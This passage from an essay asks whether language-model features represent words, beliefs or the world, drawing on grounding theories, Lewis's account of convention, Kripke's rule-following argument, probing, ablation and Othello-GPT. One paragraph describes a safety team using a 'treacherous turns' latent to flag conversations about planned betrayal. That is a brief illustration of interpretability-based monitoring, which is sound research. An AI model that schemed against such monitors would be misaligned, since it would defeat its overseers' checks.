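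But the same argument would apply to schoolchildren. A teacher marks "Canberra" correct because the teacher believes it is, and would do so even if that belief were false. The pupil's belief is still about Australia, and the teacher's belief is part of what connects the pupil to the country. A defender of the beliefs reading can reply that pupils have other ways to connect their words with things, such as visiting Canberra. That is a real difference, but the reading then depends on a text-trained model's lack of those other connections, and no longer on the fact that raters give the rewards.

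Belief is also an awkward stopping point because beliefs are themselves about something. A state that represents that people think the bridge is red must also represent the bridge, at least indirectly. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can lack world-directed content and still have competence that bears on the world, at least in the case of understanding.

### The case for the world

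In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states can be about things outside language if they carry information about those things and a history of selection has given them the function of carrying it. The title adapts the name of Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols in a computer could have meaning of their own when a program connects them only to other symbols. He compared this to learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

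They think the first condition is easy to meet, since text carries traces of the things that led people to write it. For example, we tend to recount events in the order they happened. This connection to the world passes through other people, but so do many of our own. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from others, yet our thoughts are still about uranium. They regard a language model as a further link in this chain of testimony. They reply that form and meaning are less separable than Bender and Koller assume in their octopus argument.

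For the second condition, they rely mostly on fine-tuning. When developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, so training keeps states that carry the right information. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that this training history gets its connection to the world from human raters. He adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, which selection shaped for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when the test is linguistic adequacy. The objection is strongest where raters judge by how convincing an answer sounds. It is weaker when a rater looks up the height of the bridge and marks down a wrong figure, because the rating then depends partly on the bridge itself.

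The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raised a different worry in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure, and models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if they had content only because of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states have content, since many simple animals have states with content. Suppose one model is pre-trained and then fine-tuned, while another is only pre-trained but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the second model's states would lack any content that the first model's states owe to fine-tuning. Two identical features could therefore need different labels, and no test on the finished networks would reveal this.

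They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. Their best case is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found that it encodes the state of the board in a way that affects its predictions. But a list of Othello moves determines the position of every piece, whereas text about a bridge, however extensive, doesn't determine the bridge's condition.

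*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also objects that an appeal to history alone risks making reference too thin, reducing it to a link from a token back through the training data to some object. *Meaning without reference in large language models* avoids the issue by holding that meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a system's internal states relate to one another. On that view, we can't determine what a state means from the training data or the objective. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that the theory applies to language models, because it presupposes representations of external properties that don't come from language.

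### A tourist, a misconception and Santa Claus

The three readings agree on most passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. They differ when a tourist crosses the Bay Bridge to Oakland but writes home about crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature that fires on this letter is correct if it represents a pattern in words or what the writer believes, but wrong if it represents which bridge the tourist crossed.

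A second hypothetical feature, which researchers have labelled "true statement", shows a further difference between the three readings. If the feature is about words, it represents that people often write such a sentence. If it is about beliefs, it represents that people generally believe the sentence, and if it is about the world, it represents that the sentence is true.

| The feature fires on | Words | Beliefs | World |
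|---|---|---|---|
| The tourist's letter (bridge feature) | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| "The Moon is made of green cheese" | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| A surprising but true finding from an unread thesis | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the Great Wall sentence wherever people wrote it. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on questions that invite popular misconceptions and found that the largest were generally the least truthful. This favours the view that features are about words, at least in models without much fine-tuning. But text also contains corrections, often after a phrase such as "contrary to popular belief". A model can predict both kinds of passage better if it tracks which sources are careful, so pre-training also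 somewhat favours features that follow the truth.

Santa Claus is a harder case for the view that features are about the world. A feature can covary with mentions of Santa, but because he does not exist, it cannot covary with him or have been selected for carrying information about him. The views that features are about words or beliefs avoid this problem, since people write about Santa and many children believe in him. A purely historical account might even imply that a Santa feature is about Saint Nicholas, the fourth-century bishop from whom the name derives, although stories about Santa and his reindeer are not about the bishop.

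Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish basic representations from complex ones, which draw some of their meaning from other representations. This distinction could explain how a feature can represent Santa even though he doesn't exist. The feature might get its content from features for a man, a beard, a sleigh and presents. Evidence for this would have to come from how the model uses the feature, since a single direction in activation space doesn't show which other features contribute to its content. For the bridge feature, researchers checked whether passages and pictures involved the bridge, and they could collect the same kind of evidence for Santa.

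### Maps recovered from text

Some of the best-known evidence for the world reading comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads a property off activations, to predict latitude and longitude, and tested it on names it had not seen. They did the same for dates, such as the years in which historical figures died. They scored the probes by

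$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For the largest model, the score was about 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but less than half for places within New York City. When the researchers left a whole country out of the probe's training, its predictions there became worse but stayed better than chance.

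We would expect most of this if the features were about words. People mention neighbouring towns together, so word counts contain geographical information. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from the statistics of newspaper text, without a neural network. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh did the same for places in Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Text can therefore yield a map of a fictional place, so finding a map in a model is not enough to show that the model represents the real world.

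Later work points the same way. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives models random walks through an invented arrangement of fruits and recovers the arrangement with a linear probe. That arrangement exists only in the prompt. A more informative test would use places whose locations people often get wrong. Many people are surprised, for example, that Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles. If a model's errors matched such misconceptions, that would suggest the feature is about words or beliefs rather than the world, though the test would need careful controls for the probe's own errors.

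Matching structure is also not enough for a model to represent the world, because some mapping between two sets of things is trivially easy to find, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that the model must also exploit the match to succeed at its task.

### Do models converge on one reality?

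In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that the activations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, a researcher can give one pictures and the other their captions, list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each activation space, and count how many neighbours the lists share. Other measures compare the two spaces as a whole.

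*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces the accidental similarity between larger models to their width and depth. For many whole-space measures, the score that unrelated models would get by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so wider models look more alike. Measures that count shared nearest neighbours are much less affected. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs. Depth causes a second problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two models with 32 layers each, that match is the best of 1,024 comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

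Their correction shuffles the pairs so that captions no longer belong to their pictures, then repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. A score counts only if it beats the scores from the shuffled pairs. After correction, the convergence in whole-space measures largely disappeared. The representations still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the dispute by arranging the measures from weak to strong. The Platonic claim needs the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weak end.

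Even perfect agreement between models would not settle whether their features are about words, beliefs or the world. A vision model and a language model might both place huskies near wolves. The animals look alike, people write similar things about them, and people think of them as related, so all three readings predict this result. Landau and Keren accept that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but deny that this shows they have recovered the structure of reality. To show that, researchers would have to identify which internal states carry content and explain how those states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks.

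### What images and rewards change

Images can supply distinctions that text leaves out. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent when text does not distinguish them. A natural way to write this is $P_{w_1}(\cdot \mid c) = P_{w_2}(\cdot \mid c)$ for every context $c$, where $P_w(\cdot \mid c)$ gives the probabilities of the next token after $c$ when the world is in state $w$. If nobody has described two shades of red paint differently, a model cannot learn a feature for the difference from text, but a camera might record it. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) discusses the suggestion that text-trained models resemble people less on dimensions of meaning that involve perception and action.

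The Golden Gate Bridge feature belongs to a model that accepts images, so its response to a photograph is not evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. Training on images also doesn't guarantee content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP a poor candidate for such content because its training only rewards matching pictures with captions. They say the same of SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions into steps but doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds. In their later summary, they are more hopeful about models that learn from images, language and a robot's movements together, since training then keeps some of the model's states because they help produce a result in the world.

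Developers now also train models on programming tasks in which the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. People wrote the tests, but no rater has to believe that a particular answer works. Such training could preserve a feature for errors in code, like the one that fired on "rihgt", because the errors make programs fail. The gap between words and world is unusually small in this case because the text itself works or fails. Most of what a model writes about the Golden Gate Bridge is not checked by any comparable test.

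## Can the conventions of human language give a feature its meaning?

English speakers call a bridge a "bridge" and French speakers call it a "pont", and neither word suits bridges better. Each word has its meaning by convention, and that convention makes it a mistake to call a tunnel a bridge. If a language model's features could acquire the meanings of such words, the features would have a standard of correctness that didn't depend on what training selected them for.

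### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they found the line busy, so one had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, though it would have worked just as well if they had expected the other person to do it.

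Roughly, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and wants to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative they would have followed just as willingly if the others had. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge: members know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

W. V. Quine had doubted that language could rest on convention, because people would seem to need a language in which to agree on one. Lewis replied with a game in which signals acquire meanings without any such agreement. He took the setting from the legend of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church sees whether the British are coming by land or by sea and hangs one lantern or two. Revere sees only the lanterns and warns the countryside about one of the routes. Suppose that the two routes are equally likely, and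 that both men get 1 if Revere warns about the right route and 0 if he doesn't. Their average payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{1 if Revere is right about land}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{1 if Revere is right about sea}].$$

| The sexton's signals | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 |
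| The same signal every night | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the two men use different codes, the lanterns still covary perfectly with the British route and share one full bit of information with it, yet Revere gets the route wrong every time. So even perfect covariation doesn't determine what the lanterns mean to the men. That depends on their using the same code, and the payoffs favour neither of the two codes they could share. But if they happen to use the same one and it works, each has a reason to expect the other to use it again, so precedent is enough to sustain it.

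Lewis argued that any convention of this kind is also a norm. If the code calls for one lantern for a march by land and the sexton hangs two, he acts against what both men want and what Revere had good reason to expect, so Revere can fault him. But if most people in a town go to bed before midnight, someone who stays up later hasn't done anything wrong. A convention therefore supplies a prescriptive norm, the kind that applies to the bus conductor but not to the frog.

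### Plus and quus

For precedent to supply a standard, there must be a fact about what counts as going on in the same way. In 1982 Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, published an argument that this is much harder to explain than it looks. Suppose a woman has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

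$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past usage is 5.

Kripke argued that she could not show she meant plus by pointing out that she was disposed all along to answer 125. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, whereas addition covers them all. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If "plus" meant whatever function she is disposed to compute, those mistakes would be correct values of a slightly different function, which is the disjunction problem again. The sceptic also asked what she ought to answer, which her dispositions do not establish because they explain only what she will answer.

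A network's dispositions are easier to record than a person's, but the record doesn't show which outputs are errors. Suppose that a small network trained only on sums of numbers below 57 gives 5 for 68 + 57. A researcher could run it on every pair of numbers it accepts and list the outputs, but nothing in the list would mark the 5 as an error. The training data wouldn't either, because they fit both addition and a function that gives 5 for 68 + 57. The 5 counts as an error because the people who built the network wanted it to add.

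The solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein appeals to a community. Other people accept the woman as someone who means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she slips. Critics have asked why many people's dispositions should determine meaning any better than one person's, since a whole community might forget to carry. This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of meaning, but for language models we can assume that people's words have meanings and ask whether a model can share those meanings.

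### Joining an existing language

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two inscriptions of the false sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants trace one in the sand by chance, and Luke, a logic student, sends the other as a text message. Luke knows of Peano only from reading that sentence. Gödel actually proved the result, so Luke's one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke's message still makes a false statement about Peano, while the ants' pattern states nothing.

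Following Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the history of the word. Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Neither Luke nor a language model has met Peano, but the text the model learned from has the same history. This is also a reply to the octopus argument, because the model's input is more than bare form. They conclude that the question is whether a language model belongs to our speech community, and they leave it open. A model's use of language looks much more like Luke's than like the ants', but using a name may also require at least an implicit intention to use it as others do.

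Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, likewise look for meaning outside the system. They invent a bank customer, Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever don't find the answer in the network's calculations, so they turn to its causal history. Programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program might have assessed people's political affiliation instead.

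Grindrod argues that language models use words meaningfully. He separates theories of how mental states get content from theories of how words get it, and he doubts that pre-training gives a model's internal states the functions that teleosemantics requires. But because we deal with these models through language, he thinks theories of linguistic meaning are the right ones to apply, and he tries two of them.

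The first comes from Gareth Evans, who held in 1982 that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers have direct dealings with the thing and can add to the information, while consumers rely on what others pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod regards language models as consumers of every name they use. As evidence that they have absorbed the relevant information, he cites tests in which a model has to identify "Barbara" as a person and "NHS" as an organisation. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, partly to settle which of several people with the same name they mean. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that what people go on to say could settle who is meant.

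The second theory Grindrod considers is Millikan's account of public language. On her view, people keep reproducing a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, and the word is conventional because a different one could have done the same job. Unlike Lewis's definition, hers doesn't require expectations or common knowledge. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from the word's history, regardless of what the speaker has in mind. Grindrod argues that training makes a large model sensitive to the reasons why people used a word in the past, so the word's function helps explain why the model produces it. He says this isn't true of a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before. That looks like a difference of degree, since a bigram model's statistics also exist only because people found the words useful.

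If either theory is right, "bridge" in a chatbot's answer means *bridge*. But Grindrod turned to theories of language because he thought the model's internal states failed the tests for mental content. We can therefore accept his argument about the model's words and still deny that its features mean anything.

### Derived meaning

Another way to extend meaning from words to features is to treat meaning as passing along a causal chain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish basic from derived meaning. The word "Shakespeare" has basic meaning when a biographer writes it and derived meaning on a photocopy of the page, even if the page fell into a faulty copier by accident. They stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. Grindrod, however, thinks a model without such states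 might still use words in a way that isn't merely derived.

Derived meaning can extend to new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another, turning a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is meaningful, though false, even if nobody has written it before, because the program copies meaningful words and preserves the sentence's structure. They suggest that language models do something similar on a larger scale. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but would presumably produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

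Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case that this account doesn't easily cover. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, so there was no earlier use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. That counts as evidence of real intentions only on theories that attribute intentions to anything whose behaviour they explain well. Whether or not the model has intentions, no existing convention for "Marion Starlight" could give content to an internal state that links the name with Robespierre.

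Lederman and Mahowald discuss the text that models produce, and their account is harder to apply to what happens inside the models. Many photocopiers first form an image of the page as a pattern of static charge on a drum. If the page contains the word "Shakespeare", part of the pattern has the same shape as the word on the page and the word on the copy, so it arguably has derived meaning. The current that powers the lamp also helps produce the copy, but it doesn't refer to anybody. A scanner produces a file of numbers that look nothing like a page. We can still call a corrupted file wrong, because engineers agreed on a format and published it.

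A feature's activation occurs between the text a model reads and the text it writes, so the activation has the right position in the chain. But it doesn't look like a word, and nobody has agreed on a format for it. If it inherits a word's meaning, something about how it works inside the model must connect it to that word.

### Features tied to tokens

At both ends of a language model, the developers' software fixes which list of numbers goes with which token. The first step replaces each token with its list, called an embedding, and the last step scores every possible next token by multiplying the final activation by another learned list for that token. No such assignment exists for the layers in between.

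Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, constructed one for several Claude models. Let $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final}}$ the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. They measured how small changes in the first affect the second and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

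$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}}}{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_\ell}, \qquad \text{score of token } w \approx \mathbf{u}_w \cdot (\mathbf{J}_\ell\, \mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_w$ is the list that the last step uses for token $w$. The score estimates how strongly an activation disposes the model to write $w$, now or later. Each token gets its own direction at every layer and serves as that direction's label, so nobody has to read top passages to come up with one.

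These directions can affect the model's answers even when it doesn't write the word. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the substituted item 70% of the time. Similarly, replacing the "France" component with the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In a wider test with 16 types of question, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials.

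This is the best case for the view that features can inherit meaning from words. In the last few layers, the directions mostly serve to produce the next token, like the nerve signals that move a speaker's tongue, which help the speaker say "spider" but don't themselves mean *spider*. But later parts of the model use the middle-layer "spider" direction to retrieve facts about spiders. The way people use the word has shaped both this direction and what the model does with it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that word-linked representations may have this role because a language model can act only by producing tokens.

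Still, the link between a direction and its token is an average disposition to write that token, and Kripke's argument shows that a disposition doesn't determine what would be correct. A token is also only a string of characters. In one experiment, the researchers made the model plan a rhyme on "light", and it ended its line with "morning light". But "light" can also mean "not heavy", and the method assigns the same direction to both uses, so the link to the token doesn't select one convention over the other.

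Even if a direction inherited a word's reference, that alone would not make it a claim that could be false. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" became the top-scoring token in several layers. There was no orange in the scene, but the model was no more mistaken than a person who thinks of an orange. A word is usually true or false of something only when someone applies it to that thing, and a list of active directions doesn't show what the model is applying them to. Gurnee and colleagues note the related limitation that "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be active without any indication of how they fit together. To support the content claim, we would need to know when an active "spider" direction amounts to treating something as a spider.

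These directions also account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. In one test, the researchers exchanged the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Something else in the activations must have kept the continuation in Spanish, and a researcher who found that pattern and labelled it "Spanish" could not justify the label by a link to the token "Spanish". The basic method also provides no single direction for a name that takes several tokens, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

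### Layers as senders and receivers

A feature might instead be part of a convention between the network's own layers. An earlier layer is like the sexton, since it has access to the input and passes a signal to a later layer, which is like Revere. Training rewards the two layers together, and more than one code between them would work, as with the lanterns.

Take a small network with two hidden units. The first has a value of 3 for pictures of horses and 0 for pictures of cows, and the second has the reverse. The output is the first value minus the second, so a positive result means "horse". Now exchange the two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The second unit responds to horses and the first to cows, but a horse still gives 3 and a cow still gives −3. In general, with input $\mathbf{x}$, incoming weights $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$, outgoing weights $v_1$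 and $v_2$, and a function $g$ that both units apply,

$$v_1\, g(\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x}) + v_2\, g(\mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}) = v_2\, g(\mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}) + v_1\, g(\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x}).$$

A layer with ten such units has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent arrangements. If we swap only the incoming weights in the two-unit network, it outputs −3 for every horse and 3 for every cow, just as Revere is always wrong when he and the sexton use different codes.

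So the signals are as arbitrary as the lantern codes. The random starting weights help determine which unit comes to respond to horses, much as an accidental first success might decide between the two codes. But Lewis's definition of a convention requires expectations and preferences, and the layers have neither, so they have no convention. Nobody can fault the sender for breaking the code, either. If a unit begins to respond to the wrong animal, training may correct that unit or change how later layers respond to it, whichever lowers the loss. But a speaker who calls tunnels "bridges" is wrong for as long as everyone else keeps to the old usage.

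We could weaken the definition by dropping the requirement for expectations. Brian Skyrms and others have shown that evolution or simple trial-and-error learning can produce codes like Lewis's among creatures that have no expectations. Millikan's account of convention doesn't require them either. On such a view, the first hidden unit's response to a cow might be an error, because the unit's responses to horses made the code useful. But this standard of error comes from a selected function, if training gives features functions at all, and not from human language. It also leaves open the same questions about which function a feature has.

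### The label's own meaning

The words of a label have conventional meanings because the labeller writes in an existing language. Lucie also asks the bank what the number 13,483 means as the output of a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit. The bank first answers that the number means nothing by itself and that it can learn something only from the network as a whole. If an analyst then labelled the neuron "late payments", those words would be about late payments as soon as the analyst wrote them, even if the neuron responded only to Lucie's taste in French films. When a language model writes the label, the theories above differ on whether the words have basic or derived meaning, but either way the meaning belongs to the label rather than to the neuron.

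A label for a word is easiest to confuse with a label for what the word refers to when a feature's name is also a token. The method of Gurnee and colleagues directly supports the label "spider" in quotation marks, meaning that the direction disposes the model to write that word. Without the quotation marks, the label is about an animal. The experiment with the spider's legs gives some support for this second reading, but the name alone does not.

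People can also create a convention about a feature. A safety team might agree to check a conversation for a planned betrayal whenever the latent labelled "treacherous turns" passes a certain threshold. Its activation would then be a signal, like the bus bell, and if a story about a corporate takeover set it off, that would be a false alarm by the team's rule. Lederman and Mahowald describe a view, developed by Cappelen and Dever, that text can have meaning because of how readers would understand it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this promising but point out that readers would understand a sentence blown into the sand by the wind equally well. The team could likewise agree to treat a randomly chosen direction as an alarm. If the team later decided that the same latent should alert them to any story about betrayal, the takeover story would no longer be a false alarm, although nothing in the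 network had changed.

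## Which experiments show more than covariation?

The words of a label get their meaning from the labeller's language, so a claim about what the feature itself does or means needs evidence from inside the network. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding (2023) set out three requirements for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about its target, the system must use that information to do its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the target. Harding took these requirements from philosophical theories such as Shea's and regards them as building blocks, not a complete definition. They correspond roughly to the covariation, use and content claims.

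Harding's example is BERT, a 2018 language model, further trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to be true, some activation must carry information about parts of speech, later layers must use that information to classify the sentence, and the activation must misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. Harding proposes a test for each condition.

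### Probes and information

The test for information uses a probe, which a researcher trains without changing the network. To probe for parts of speech, the researcher records the activation at each word, trains the probe to predict the correct part of speech from some of these activations, and tests it on others. Harding counts the information requirement as met if some probe succeeds on inputs outside its training data.

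As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains, training a probe amounts to estimating mutual information. Let $Z$ be the part of speech, $h$ the activation, and $L$ the probe's average loss in bits. Then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L,$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the part of speech before anyone looks at the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If nouns and verbs are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits. A probe that fails shows very little, because a better one might succeed.

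A successful probe can also mislead. The activation at a word usually reveals which word it is, so a powerful probe could memorise that "bridge" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. The network could not have learned these tags, because the researchers had just made them up. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

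On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A linear probe only weighs and adds the numbers in an activation. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it did almost as well on tags that had nothing to do with grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units left the probe's accuracy on parts of speech almost unchanged, at 97.2%, but lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6%.

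Critics doubted that random tags were a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the control task gives it the same random tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone.

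Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues recommend reading a probe's accuracy alongside its selectivity. Researchers now also design controls for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than the controls, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

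Even a highly selective probe supports only a covariation claim. The researcher added the probe, and the network's own later layers may not do anything similar. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probing, which relies on correlations between activity and states of the world, not on what the activity does later in the system. The probes that recovered latitude and longitude from place names have the same limitation.

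### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers find out what later layers do with a feature by changing it during a run and seeing how the output changes. Ablation removes the feature, for example by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces it with its value from a run on a different input. Steering adds a chosen amount of the feature, and is closely related to clamping, the method used on the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

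In a layer with two neurons, an activation of (2, 6) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6 along the earlier direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Intervention | New activation | Amount of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | 6 |
| Ablation | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| Patching, from a run in which the amount is 1 | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| Steering, by adding 10 | (8, 14) | 16 |

To show that a model uses a piece of information, Harding requires an ablation to make the output worse in the way one would expect if the model had lost that particular information. A worse output alone isn't enough, because damage almost anywhere in a network can cause one. She discusses a referee's example in which a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If an ablation removes the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If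 the probabilities instead shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the predictions have changed, but the model still has the information that the subject is singular.

The ablation must also leave other information intact. If the same activation also encodes which noun is the subject, and the ablation scrambles that information, the model may give "is" and "are" similar probabilities even though it still represents "man" as singular and "children" as plural. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions barely change. Nobody can check every property, so she suggests choosing those that appear in rival explanations and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size.

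### Othello-GPT

Much of the early evidence for use came from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave the model each game only as a list of squares, such as A4, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. It had not just memorised games, since a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

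They then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

For the intervention, the researchers took an unfinished game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified that square differently. They repeated the change at every layer from the fourth onwards, because the next layer otherwise tended to restore the original disc. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in legal play, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors by this standard, and the predictions after the change averaged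 0.12. Over another 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially informative because those boards could not have appeared in the training data.

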